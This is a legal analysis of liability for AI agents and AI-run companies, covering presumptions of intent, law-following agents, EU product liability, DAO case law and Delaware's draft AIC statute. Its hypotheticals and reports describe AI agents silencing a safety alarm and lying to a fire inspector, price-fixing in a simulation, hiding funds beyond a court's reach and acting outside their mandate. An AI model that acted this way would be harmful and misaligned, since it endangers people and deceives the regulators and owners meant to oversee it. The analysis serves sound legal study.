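Ayres and Balkin offer two ways to close this gap. Courts could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They could also apply an objective standard, which compares conduct with what a reasonable person would have done and ignores the defendant's state of mind. The people who design, maintain or use an AI program would have to behave reasonably, even where a human defendant would be liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or on purpose. Stricter duties would still apply, so a firm that used AI to manage clients' money would owe them the same high standard of loyalty and care as a human adviser.

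Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give software the benefit of a subjective test, because the law's reasons for considering states of mind don't apply to it. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in cases about threats to show that the speaker understood the effect of his words, because people who fear punishment for innocent mistakes may stop speaking. Software has no liberty of its own to protect and doesn't censor itself out of fear.

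But the people who use the software can still fear liability. An owner who publishes through an agent might be liable for a careless error that the law would forgive if she had written the words herself. That may be acceptable for false statements to fire inspectors, but it is less so for political speech. It can also be hard to judge what care is reasonable in a new trade. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that in some contexts it may be harder to decide whether an AI agent was negligent than whether it intended something.

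A presumption of intent could also lead insurers to refuse claims, because liability policies commonly exclude harm that the policyholder intended. If the law presumed that the agent intended the foreseeable results of silencing the alarm, the insurer might try to use that presumption to avoid paying the nurse. Delaware's draft bill also contains presumptions of intent, and any legislature that adopts them should state that they do not void insurance cover.

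In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) would let courts weigh several factors to decide whether to treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. A court could then find intent for a fraud claim without finding it for an insurance exclusion. This would make outcomes less predictable, since nobody would know the answer until a judge had weighed the factors. *Operational Agency* (2026) keeps the focus on people and uses an AI system's operating characteristics as evidence of human fault. For example, if the contractor built an agent that could silence alarms without telling anyone, the design would count against the contractor. This approach fits existing law best, but it offers little help when the humans took sensible care and the agent lied anyway.

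### Legal duties for the agent itself

O'Keefe and colleagues would go further and have the law impose duties directly on AI agents. An agent would become a "legal actor", which has duties but need not have rights. It could not own property or sue anyone, but a court could find that it had broken the law. They compare the agent to a knife that could sense an impending murder and retract its blade. It would be reasonable to require such a knife to do so.

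The duty would work mainly through how agents are designed. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when disobedience would be bad for the people they serve. A henchman running the cold store would follow safety rules only as long as the expected fine exceeded the cost of the electricity needed to comply. A law-following agent would treat those rules as limits on what it could do for the owner. People who deployed henchmen could be held liable afterwards. In some high-stakes settings, people would have to show that an agent reliably followed the law before they deployed it. O'Keefe and colleagues are firmest about agents working for governments and leave open what private firms should have to prove.

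Much of the argument concerns whether an agent can break a rule that depends on knowledge or intent. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest inferring both from evidence, as courts do with people. An agent might count as knowing any information its user had entered. Its instructions and written reasoning could show what it was trying to do. Lawmakers could also drop the requirement of knowledge or intent and ask whether a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. In the case of the message to the fire inspector, the log would probably show what the agent knew and intended.

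Critics object that this treats software too much like a person and lets its makers shift the blame. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that developers and users would keep their own responsibility, including a duty to make sure that their agents follow the law. This reply is fair in principle, but the agent's duty adds nothing to the compensation available to the nurse, who still needs somebody with money to pay her. Shruti Rajagopalan points out, in a paper abstract included in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman corporations to Hindu idols and rivers, have always worked through human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace.

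In practice, someone also has to choose which laws matter, because requiring agents to obey every regulation perfectly would make them useless. An agent might interpret the law in an unusual way and act on that interpretation confidently. Claude Opus 5 fixed prices in the vending simulation, which showed that an agent can understand a law and still break it. Its successor's refusal to collude suggests that developers can build more law-abiding agents, although a result from a simulated vending business may not hold for an agent running an ammonia plant.

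For the nurse, the main attraction is that a law-following agent might never have silenced the alarm. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that liability after the event is enough, partly because violations can be hard to detect and corporate defendants may lack the assets to pay damages. Their proposal reduces the number of accidents someone must pay for, but it doesn't change the older rules on who pays.

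### European law in December 2026

The nurse's position will soon improve in the European Union. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. Member states must write it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service from that date. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that the directive covers cloud services and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

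Suppose the cold store opened in Hamburg in 2027. Under the directive (Council of the EU, 2024), a company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so the firm could be liable for control software that it wrote but never sold. If the contractor supplied the system under its own name, the contractor would also be a manufacturer, and the model's developer could be liable as the maker of a defective component. If several companies are liable, the nurse can claim the full amount from any of them, which matters a great deal if the firm has $5 million and the developer has billions.

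The claimant would have to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. The directive lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once she has made a plausible case, and the court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to comply. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules are well suited to AI agents because few outsiders can explain the agents' decisions.

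Manufacturers that control a product's updates can't avoid liability by showing that an update introduced the defect after the sale. They can still avoid it if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. AI developers may rely on this defence often, because they don't fully understand how their models work. Countries can exclude this defence, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to do so.

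Germany has gone further on evidence. Its new act, published on October 27, lets courts order third parties such as software suppliers to disclose evidence, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). The nurse could seek the agent's logs from the model's developer even if she had sued only the firm. If the developer refused, the court would not presume a defect, and the developer could protect its trade secrets. Still, she would have a way to obtain records that the agent could not have altered.

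The directive has large gaps. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of non-professional data. A food company whose stock spoiled in the cold store would need another legal basis. The directive also does not require AI-run firms to hold capital or buy insurance, so it still matters whether a contractor or developer is solvent. If every liable company is insolvent, member states may, but need not, compensate victims through special schemes, preferably without public money. At an April hearing described in the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), Germany's consumer federation said that lawmakers should set up a compensation fund if future cases showed a need. The chamber of commerce argued that the bill already went too far and would make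 products more expensive.

Many countries will probably miss the deadline. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer, according to Reed Smith, and Germany followed in October. On December 4, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had still not published a draft law, although its government says it will be on time. Where a country is late, anyone suing a private company generally has to rely on the old national law, which judges will interpret in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. Britain is further behind. Its Law Commission proposed similar treatment for software and AI in October 2026 and expects to issue a final report in late 2027.

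A second European law, the proposed AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who must prove fault. It would have reduced the evidence that claimants needed, let courts request information from AI providers and presumed causation in some circumstances, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it expected to drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement", according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The formal notice of withdrawal appeared on October 6, 2025. A bakery that lost a week's trade because the ammonia closed its street therefore has to rely on national law. It would usually need to prove fault without the directive's help, and in many countries it could not recover a purely financial loss even if it proved fault.

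## What happened when courts dealt with organisations run by code?

The closest tested precedents for AI-run firms are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which Wyoming has allowed to register since 2021. American courts have had to decide how a DAO can be sued, who pays its debts and whether a government can block code that nobody controls. The rulings are weaker authority than their fame suggests, because most came early in a lawsuit and one came in a case the defendant never contested.

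### How a DAO works

A DAO operates through smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. A smart contract carries out a fixed instruction when somebody triggers it, such as releasing a deposit to whoever supplies the right password. It isn't necessarily a contract in the legal sense. Holders of the DAO's tokens can propose changes and vote on them, and anyone can usually buy tokens.

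The trading service bZx led to two of the main court cases. Its users put up collateral and bet on the prices of cryptocurrencies with borrowed money. The founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, ran it from 2019 through a company called bZeroX LLC. The company held administrator keys, which let it rewrite the code, suspend trading and move users' funds. In August 2021 the founders handed the keys to a DAO and dissolved the company. From then on, token holders usually discussed a proposal on an online forum, took an informal poll and then held a binding vote on the blockchain. They voted, for example, to rename the organisation Ooki DAO and to compensate users whose money had been stolen.

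In an AI-run firm the agent makes the choices, including some that nobody foresaw, whereas at bZx people made the choices and the code carried them out. A smart contract can have a disastrous bug, but it can't decide to mislead a fire inspector, as an agent could. A DAO also often has thousands of participants and no registered company, while the invoice-checking firm has one owner and an LLC. The DAO cases are therefore most useful for AI-run firms that never registered or that have lost their owner.

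### Suing an organisation with no address

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, sued Ooki DAO in September 2022, alleging that it was running an unregistered trading platform and failing to check its customers' identities. The DAO had no physical address and no publicly identifiable person to accept the court papers, according to *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022), so the CFTC put them in the help chat box on the DAO's website and on its discussion forum. Soon afterwards somebody posted on the forum about the lawsuit and what to do next.

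Four outside groups objected, including the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz. One of their arguments was that a DAO is a technology, so suing it was like suing the internet. Judge William Orrick disagreed. He reasoned that the CFTC could have sued bZeroX LLC over its use of the keys, so it could sue the organisation that now held them. He treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, which in California means "two or more persons joined by mutual consent for common lawful purpose". He seemed to include token holders who never voted, since he saw no reason to own a token except the power to vote.

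Orrick was still careful about notice. When the CFTC told him that Bean and Kistner held tokens, he ordered the agency to serve them too, and he declared the DAO served only after the agency had done so (Orrick, 2022).

Nobody appeared for the defence, which may have been sensible for each token holder, because anyone who did would have identified themselves as a participant. In June 2023 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California entered a default judgment in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023). It ordered the DAO to stop breaking the law and to pay $214,514 for each of three violations, or $643,542 in total. Judge Orrick also ordered the removal of the DAO's website, which he thought might be the only way to give the injunction any effect. The CFTC (2023) noted that this part of the order also covered any outside company that hosted the site or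 registered its domain name.

The default judgment against Ooki DAO has limited value as precedent, according to legal experts cited in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*. In a default, the court accepts the plaintiff's well-pleaded facts as true, so no one tested the CFTC's account of who controlled what.

An AI-run firm with an LLC would be much easier to serve with a summons, because it must have a registered agent. An unregistered firm that sells online would probably have a chat box too, but notice worked in Ooki's case because people were reading the forum. If only the AI agent reads the summons, it could be logged as "no issue", as the late opening at Andon Market was.

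A court also needs some connection between the defendant and the country. Orrick relied on three: the DAO offered its service to Americans, token holders voted while in the United States, and the founders promoted it from there. If a firm had no token holders, a plaintiff would lose the second connection and possibly the third. The first might well be enough for a firm that sells to Americans, though the question is still unsettled for DAOs. Mix (2026), in *O Brother, Where Art DAO?*, reminds litigants to check that they are filing in the correct court.

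### Token holders as partners

The CFTC's lawsuit named only the organisation, although Orrick's orders cite a settlement the agency reached with Bean, Kistner and bZeroX LLC on the day it sued. Private plaintiffs want a defendant with money, so they have sued individual members.

In November 2021 a hacker emailed a bZx developer a Word document containing malicious software. The developer opened it, and the hacker obtained a key that unlocked users' funds on two of the three blockchains bZx used. About $55 million disappeared. The DAO approved a compensation plan that, according to the victims, would take thousands of years to repay them in full. Nineteen users, who had lost $1.7 million between them, sued for negligence.

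Their case depended on an old rule of partnership law. In California, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are partners, whether or not they meant to be, unless they have formed a company or other registered entity. Partners have no limited liability, and a creditor can pursue any of them for the whole debt. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California found it plausible that the token holders were partners, because they could vote on how to run the business and could vote to pay themselves from its treasury. On this reasoning, every token holder was a partner, so a person with $50 of tokens could in principle owe $55 million.

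The defendants called this a radical expansion of partnership law. The court answered that the founders had chosen not to register the DAO as an LLC or any other limited-liability entity. It quoted Kistner, who had said on a public call that when regulators asked the service to comply, nothing could be done "because we've given it all to the community". The founders had owned a limited-liability company until that August and gave it up hoping to escape regulation.

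The court let the claims against Kistner and two investment companies go ahead. It dismissed bZeroX LLC and a sister company because the complaint did not allege that either had held tokens. It also dismissed Bean without prejudice, although it thought he had plausibly been a partner. These were rulings on a motion to dismiss, where the judge decides only whether the alleged facts, if true, would support a claim.

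A second California court reached a similar result on narrower grounds. Lido DAO runs a service that pools customers' ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and stakes it, which means locking it up to help validate transactions in return for a reward. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens on an exchange, lost money and sued, claiming that the tokens were unregistered securities. According to Midpage's *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, the defence was that Lido is only software and cannot be sued, and that its large investors were not partners in any case. Those investors included Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, which had backed a similar argument in the Ooki case.

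Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025) describes how Judge Vince Chhabria rejected most of the defence in November 2024. Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024) reports that he relied chiefly on the allegation that the investors had "meaningfully participated" in governing the DAO. He dismissed the claims against one investor. This is better for small holders than the bZx ruling, which made every token holder a partner, but it may not protect all of them. Goldman, in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, points out that someone who buys tokens later and becomes a partner could take on potentially limitless liability for earlier events. He recommends forming a proper legal entity.

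Much of this would apply directly to an AI-run firm. If two friends launch an invoice-checking agent, split the profits and never register a company, they are probably partners, even if the agent makes every decision. A single founder who doesn't register can't be a partner, since a partnership needs two people, but she is also personally liable for the business's debts. In both cases, registering a company would protect the founders from that liability.

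Chhabria's test would work less well for investors in an unregistered AI-run firm. An investor who votes on prices participates in the business, but one who leaves everything to the agent arguably doesn't. Investors would therefore have a better defence the more control they handed over, just as founders already benefit from inattention under the rules on limited liability. The bZx approach would cover these passive investors too, but it would expose people with a trivial stake and no say to ruinous liability.

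### Code that nobody owns

Bean and Kistner gave their keys to a group. The developers of Tornado Cash destroyed theirs.

Tornado Cash hides the path of cryptocurrency payments. A user deposits, say, 100 ether into a pool, receives a password, and later uses it to withdraw 100 ether to a different account. If thousands of people do this, an observer can't tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit. In 2020 more than 1,100 people took part in an online ceremony that permanently removed anyone's ability to change, delete or control at least twenty of the service's smart contracts, including the pools. A DAO came later, but its members could vote only on optional features.

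North Korean hackers used Tornado Cash to launder stolen money, and in August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned it, which barred Americans from dealing with it. Six users sued the Treasury, including one who had used the service to donate to Ukraine without attracting the attention of Russian hackers.

In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Willett (2024), writing for a federal appeals court, ruled for the users. The sanctions statute lets the president block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. The court held that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner must be able to keep other people out. Nobody could keep anyone out of the pools, so they were not property and the Treasury had no power to block them. The Treasury argued that Tornado Cash profited from the pools much as an inventor profits from a patent. Willett replied that any fees came from a separate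 contract that people could still change. He left it to Congress to update the 1977 statute. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

The sanctions hadn't been very effective either. The pools kept running throughout, and Willett noted that the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money. Only people who obeyed the law, such as the donor to Ukraine, had to stop using the pools.

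The ruling interprets one statute and does not make code immune from the law. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* adds that many DAOs keep some control over their services, so the ruling's reasoning would seem not to apply to them. Ooki DAO's token holders, for example, could suspend trading.

Most AI agents are even less like the Tornado Cash pools, because they run on computers that somebody owns and can turn off. But a court may not be able to reach the firm's money. Suppose the invoice firm's agent moves its $9,000 into an unchangeable smart contract that will release it only to pay for cloud computing. The customers could win their $300,000 judgment and still be unable to collect the $9,000, because no bank holds it and the founder has no key. Ordering her to hand it over would be useless, so the law would have to forbid the arrangement before anyone made it.

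### The people who wrote the code

Governments have also pursued developers of Tornado Cash. According to Willett's opinion, American prosecutors charged Roman Storm and Roman Semenov with money laundering, and Dutch authorities arrested Alexey Pertsev.

Private plaintiffs have had less success. Anyone can list a token on the cryptocurrency exchange Uniswap without approval, and some of the tokens were frauds. Investors sued the exchange's developer, its founder and several venture capital firms in 2022, lost, and tried again under state consumer protection law. In March 2026 Judge Katherine Polk Failla dismissed that case for good. Bitcoinist's *Crypto Exchange Uniswap Prevails In High-Profile Rug Pull Lawsuit* (2026) reports her view that creating a place where fraud could happen is different from helping to commit it. She compared Uniswap to a bank that unknowingly processes a money launderer's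 payments.

AI developers will probably want to use this reasoning, and sometimes it will fit. If a fraudster instructs an agent to write fake invoices, the developer resembles the bank. But the Uniswap investors were cheated by scammers, whom the founder, Hayden Adams, could blame. When an agent invents a discount on its own to win a better price from a supplier, there is no scammer to blame, so the developer would need another defence.

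### What Wyoming offers in return for registration

Wyoming has tried to give DAOs the legal entity that the California courts found missing. Its 2021 law lets a DAO become a kind of LLC, which gives its members limited liability. In return, the DAO must have a registered agent in the state and publicly identify the smart contracts it runs on. As passed, the law allowed founders to place management in the smart contracts, but only if someone could still update the code. After Tornado Cash, that condition looks wise from a regulator's point of view. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* observes that when a statute requires contracts to "be capable of upgrade or amendment", a DAO that complies may bring its code back within reach of sanctions.

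In 2024 Wyoming added the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA. The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 23, Senate* (2024) requires a DUNA to have at least 100 members who have joined by mutual consent. It can trade at a profit but must use the proceeds for its nonprofit purpose, as Unlock Blockchain (2024) explains. In exchange, the law treats the association as separate from its members when somebody sues over a contract or an injury, according to CryptoSlate's *Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act*. An article from Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency arm, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act*, adds that the association can open bank accounts, pay taxes and receive court papers. The firm has a stake in the idea because of its position in the Lido case, but the benefits are real, and several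 help plaintiffs as much as members.

The DUNA also lets code serve as an organisation's rules. In *The Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act, Section-by-Section*, Byrne (2024), a lawyer who worked on an early DAO prototype in 2014, calls the language revolutionary because members can in effect agree that "the smart contract is the contract". Bayern's operating agreement, which requires an LLC to do whatever a program determines, achieves something similar without a special statute.

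Even so, the DUNA is a poor fit for AI-run firms. It is a nonprofit, so it doesn't suit a founder who wants the profits, and it is designed for organisations with humans in charge. Under the Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 21, Senate* (2026), an administrator is a "person" who carries out tasks "at the direction of the membership". An AI agent probably couldn't hold that post, although it could do the work.

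The membership rule is also easier to satisfy than it looks. Bayern's imaginary company had 1,000 members who each joined for a nominal payment, and the 100 that a DUNA needs would be cheaper. The association survives if some of them leave. Under the Wyoming Legislature's *Unincorporated nonprofit associations-amendments*, a DUNA with fewer than 100 members automatically becomes an ordinary nonprofit association, unless its own rules provide otherwise. The member count shows that people once agreed to join, but not that any of them is watching the software. Argentina's 2026 bills also have clauses on DAOs.

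### A firm with no members

Suppose a founder launches an AI agent that sells translations, gives it its own cryptocurrency account and disappears without ever forming a company. The agent mistranslates the dosage on a medicine label, and several patients fall ill.

The Ooki ruling is of limited help with firms run by AI, because unincorporated associations and partnerships both need at least two persons. Judge Orrick wrote that "someone must be responsible" for the unregistered trading platform, but that case involved thousands of possible token holders, and the objectors never denied that those holders were people.

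The patients would also face a problem with federal procedure. Rule 17(b), first adopted in 1937, determines who can be sued in federal court by sorting defendants into individuals, corporations and unincorporated associations. *Can a DAO Be Sued?*, by Frankle, Lorch and Roberts, describes how MakerDAO, a cryptocurrency lending organisation, has tried to stay out of court by arguing that it fits none of these categories. The argument is rather strained for an organisation whose members vote, but much stronger for an agent that is only software and has no members, so the patients would have to find the founder and sue her for releasing it.

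They would be better off if she had followed Bayern's method and left behind an LLC with no owner. A court might decide that the LLC had dissolved, but until then it would be a legal person with a name, a registered agent and perhaps a bank account. This supports Gervais and Nay's view that a company gives courts a defined target.

The Ooki judgment's order to take down the website would work in either case. It also applied to the companies that hosted the site and registered its name, which have addresses, staff and lawyers. A court could give the same order to the translation agent's web host without knowing who owned the agent, or whether anyone did.

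## What would Delaware's draft law require?

Delaware may soon allow a kind of company called the AIC, which would give people harmed by an AI-run firm more than a web host to pursue. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a 36-page draft dated June 2, 2026, would require an AIC to have a registered name and an identified owner, who would have to keep money in the business. AICs could operate only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised, time-limited programme in which officials can exempt companies from some state rules.

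The draft took longer than planned. Governor Matt Meyer signed a resolution in July 2025 directing the state's AI Commission to design the sandbox with the Secretary of State, according to BillSponsor's *Delaware House Joint Resolution 7* (2025). The deadline for a bill was January 2026, according to EIN Presswire's *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative*. Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez told the commission that officials had "way more questions than any kind of answer", GovTech reported. At the end of 2025, the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) still expected its subcommittee to spend the coming weeks refining ideas. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer in Wilmington, was the principal drafter of the June text, according to Spotlight Delaware (2026).

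### One owner, an AI manager and no board

An AIC would have a single member and an AI agent as its manager, with no board of directors. Under the chapter on AICs, a human could be the member, but under the chapter on the sandbox, only organisations formed in Delaware could apply, and the successful applicant must become the member. The founder of the invoice-checking firm would therefore have to form an LLC, which would then form the AIC. This would put two layers of limited liability between her and her customers.

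The draft would also give the AI agent a legal status it lacks today. The agent would count as a "person" wherever the statute refers to the manager, and it would legally be the company's agent, so its decisions could bind the AIC. If the AIC lost its agent, the member would have to run the business itself and appoint a new agent within 30 days. An AIC could not own another AIC, and one with no member would dissolve. These two rules would block the simplest versions of Bayern's ownerless company.

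The AIC's registered agent would also have to keep contact details for a "member representative", who must be an individual, and forward legal papers to that person as well as to the company. If the AI agent logged a summons as "no issue", it would still reach a person who might take it seriously.

An AIC could pursue any lawful business except banking, but it must file a reasonably detailed statement of purpose, and its powers are limited to that purpose. Outsiders are treated as knowing what is in the company's public filings. Suppose the invoice firm's agent, like Claudius, agrees to buy a large quantity of onions. The Innovation Attorney explains that under Delaware law an agent's contract binds the company only if the agent had actual or apparent authority. The seller would be treated as knowing that the firm only checks invoices, so it would struggle to show that the agent appeared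 to have authority to buy onions. Treating outsiders as knowing the filings might therefore help an AIC avoid liability for its agent's mistakes at the seller's expense.

### Getting into the sandbox

A ten-member committee would decide which applicants to admit, and approval would require six votes. The Secretary of State would chair it. The Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the chair of the AI Commission would also sit on it, and any of these officials could send a designee. The governor would appoint two lawyers and two people with AI experience, and the Secretary would choose the last two members. The Secretary, her appointees and the governor's would together hold seven of the ten votes.

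Applicants must describe the business, its risks and their plan for testing it, and disclose past convictions, judgments and regulatory proceedings. They must also prove that they and the future AIC have enough capital. They can request exemptions from particular Delaware rules, but the agency that administers a rule can veto an exemption from it. The state's criminal and consumer protection laws always apply.

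Much of the application concerns shutting down. Applicants must have separate wind-down plans for finishing the test on schedule, leaving early and being expelled by officials. The expulsion plan must describe emergency measures for halting unauthorised activity by the agent and explain how the firm will meet or transfer its obligations. Applicants must also swear that they have "the technical and operational ability to terminate" the agent. The draft does not require anyone to test that claim, although the committee could require a demonstration before approving an application.

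The Secretary of State or her designee would administer the sandbox. The administrator would have ten business days to review an application, consult other agencies and make a recommendation, which is very little time to assess an agent that will control refrigeration valves. The committee would normally decide within 30 days of the filing, but it could extend that deadline by another 30 days.

### Trading inside the sandbox

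Each approved AIC would receive a registration number. Before dealing with a counterparty, it would have to give that number, its owner's name and contact details, the exact date its test is due to end and where to send complaints. It would also have to disclose that its owner has a liability shield, that Delaware does not endorse the AIC and that only the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, can hear disputes over the deal. It would not have to disclose how much capital it holds, which a supplier offering credit would probably most like to know. It would also not have to state plainly that an AI makes the decisions, although its name would have to contain "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation of it.

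An AIC may test its business "only" with counterparties, which the draft defines as organisations and not individuals, so Luna's boutique could not be an AIC. State Representative Krista Griffith, who sits on the subcommittee behind the draft, mentioned this limit as a safeguard in Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). The limit gives consumers substantial protection, but it also creates some odd cases. The invoice firm, for example, pays a freelance designer, and it is unclear whether hiring her would count as part of the test.

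The agent must document every action it takes in a signed record, which may be signed electronically. The member must document its own actions too. The operating agreement must summarise the agent's structure, abilities and training, so an owner who replaced one model with another, as Andon Labs did with Luna, might have to amend the agreement. The member must keep the records for at least two years after leaving the sandbox, show them to the administrator on request and promptly report adverse events. The draft exempts the records from Delaware's public records law, so the public would not see them.

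A test may last up to 24 months from the day the AIC receives its number. The programme must open within six months of enactment and would run for 30 months, and the whole law would expire 36 months after enactment. If the programme took the full six months to open, it would end on the same day as the law. The committee's final report is due up to six months after the last test ends, so the duty to write it could expire before the deadline. Some creditors of a dissolved AIC would have three years to sue, but the draft has no rule for claims that outlast the law.

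### Suspension and dissolution

The administrator could suspend or expel a participant immediately, and order its AIC dissolved, if there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that the participant had engaged in prohibited conduct or was about to. Such conduct includes crimes, deceptive trade practices, business outside the company's purpose and anything harmful to Delaware or its residents. Allowing action before any harm occurs is sensible because software can agree to a hundred contracts within hours.

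The participant could appeal to the committee, but its chair is the Secretary of State, who may have made the original decision. The committee's ruling would be final, because the draft excludes judicial review under the state's administrative procedure law and any other appeal. The same rule covers admissions, so if the committee let the cold store into the sandbox, neither its neighbours nor a rejected competitor could appeal.

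The Court of Chancery would have a separate power to dissolve an AIC or order a milder remedy. A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General could apply if the company had too little capital, acted outside its purpose, broke the law or had gone 30 days without an AI agent. Letting these parties apply improves on the LLC Act, which leaves such applications to members and managers. But a dissolved company's software can keep running, so officials would still depend on the owner being able to turn it off, as the owner has sworn.

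### When the owner has to pay

The owner's protection depends largely on whether the AIC is "adequately capitalized". Under section 81-102, the company must meet five conditions:

- It can continue as a going concern.
- It has sufficient capital for its line of business.
- It can pay its debts as they fall due.
- Its assets exceed its liabilities, including contingent liabilities, plus a minimum capital amount.
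- It holds cash or very liquid securities worth at least that minimum.

A contingent liability is a debt that may or may not arise, such as damages from a pending lawsuit. The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure or formula for it.

Section 81-103 would make it easier to win a case against the AIC itself. A court would presume that the agent and the company know any fact that the agent holds or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. It would also presume that the agent intends its acts and any consequences a prudent person would foresee, much as Ayres and Balkin propose. The cold store's false answer to the fire inspector would then look like an ordinary lie. The presumption of knowledge is extremely broad, because a modern AI model can derive an enormous amount from its training. Claudius, for example, would have been presumed to know about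 the Onion Futures Act. But neither presumption applies to the owner, who usually has more money. The draft also has no clause to stop an insurer from using presumed intent to refuse a claim.

Section 81-303 gives the member the same limited liability as an LLC's owner. It also protects the member if the AIC was adequately capitalised "at the time of the alleged action". In that case, a claimant cannot hold the member liable solely by arguing that the AIC was the member's instrument or legal agent. Those are natural arguments to make against someone who uses software to do business for them.

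However well capitalised the AIC is, the member is liable if it uses the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law", or if it causes or allows business that it knew or should have known was outside the company's stated purpose. The draft defines a violation as willful if the person committing it "knew or should have known" that the law prohibits that kind of conduct. That standard is closer to carelessness than to the usual meaning of "willful". It is unclear whose knowledge matters. A claimant could argue that the AIC committed the violation and that its presumed knowledge is enough. The member would reply that it is liable only if it itself "used" the company to break the law, which seems the better reading.

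Suppose the invoice firm becomes an AIC with $250,000 in cash and no debts. Its member is the founder's LLC, which has $3 million. A corporate customer loses $2 million, and a court holds the AIC liable for all of it.

If the AIC was well capitalised, for example because the Secretary had set its minimum capital at $200,000, the customer collects the AIC's $250,000 and the LLC pays nothing.

Suppose instead that the minimum was $400,000, so the AIC was undercapitalised. Section 81-402 requires the member to contribute enough to keep the company adequately capitalised, and section 81-403 lets creditors enforce that duty. The LLC should have put in about $150,000 more, so the customer can collect roughly $400,000. To get the rest from the LLC, the customer would have to prove that the AIC was the LLC's instrument or agent. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay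 and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes failing to capitalise the company as an exception to the owner's protection. The draft law's exception is narrower, because undercapitalisation removes a defence without making the owner liable for everything.

In a third version, the agent starts investing customers' spare cash, which has nothing to do with checking invoices. The founder sees the statements and lets it continue, and the investments lose the $2 million. Her LLC is then liable even though the AIC had plenty of capital. The LLC is likewise liable if it uses the AIC to send fake invoices, and the founder may then also owe the money personally because she took part in the fraud.

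| Situation | Customer collects from the AIC | Customer collects from the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | $250,000 | Nothing |
| Undercapitalised by $150,000 | $250,000 | $150,000, or $1.75 million if the AIC was the owner's instrument or agent |
| Outside its purpose, with the owner's knowledge | $250,000 | $1.75 million |
| Used for fraud | $250,000 | $1.75 million |

The customer could collect the larger sums only if the LLC still had its $3 million. Applicants must prove their own capital when they apply, but the continuing duty covers only the AIC's capital. If the LLC had $50,000 left at the time of the loss, the customer would collect at most $300,000 in the third version.

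### Could a large claim undo the shield?

The first row of the table may be wrong. Once the customer sues, its $2 million claim is at least a contingent liability, so the AIC needs more than $2.2 million in assets to be adequately capitalised, but it has only $250,000. If the LLC, as the AIC's member, must "make additional capital contributions as necessary", it owes the AIC about $1.95 million. The customer can enforce that debt and recover its whole loss from the LLC, even though the LLC did nothing wrong.

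Counting the claim at less than face value would only delay the full bill. If the AIC had a 25% chance of losing, its accountants might record a liability of $500,000, and the LLC would owe about $450,000. After a judgment against the AIC, the liability would no longer be contingent, and the amount the LLC owed would rise to $1.95 million.

The owner's lawyers would have good replies. Section 81-303 tests capital at the time of the act, so a later claim can't retroactively remove that protection. The same section frees the member from the company's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise". After dissolution, another section limits what ordinary claimants can recover from the member to the assets the member received in the winding-up. That limit makes little sense if the member must already cover every claim. A member could also try to benefit from it by dissolving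 the AIC as soon as something went wrong.

The customer would answer that the top-up duty is a separate obligation, which the draft expressly lets creditors enforce, and that the definition presumably includes "contingent liabilities" on purpose. A court would probably hesitate to read the duty so broadly, because that would nearly abolish limited liability in a statute meant to provide it. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the purpose, as with any LLC, is that owners "are not automatically liable". Still, Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the law professor Ann Lipton questions whether an AIC would give its owners the intended protection, and her doubt has a basis in the draft's wording.

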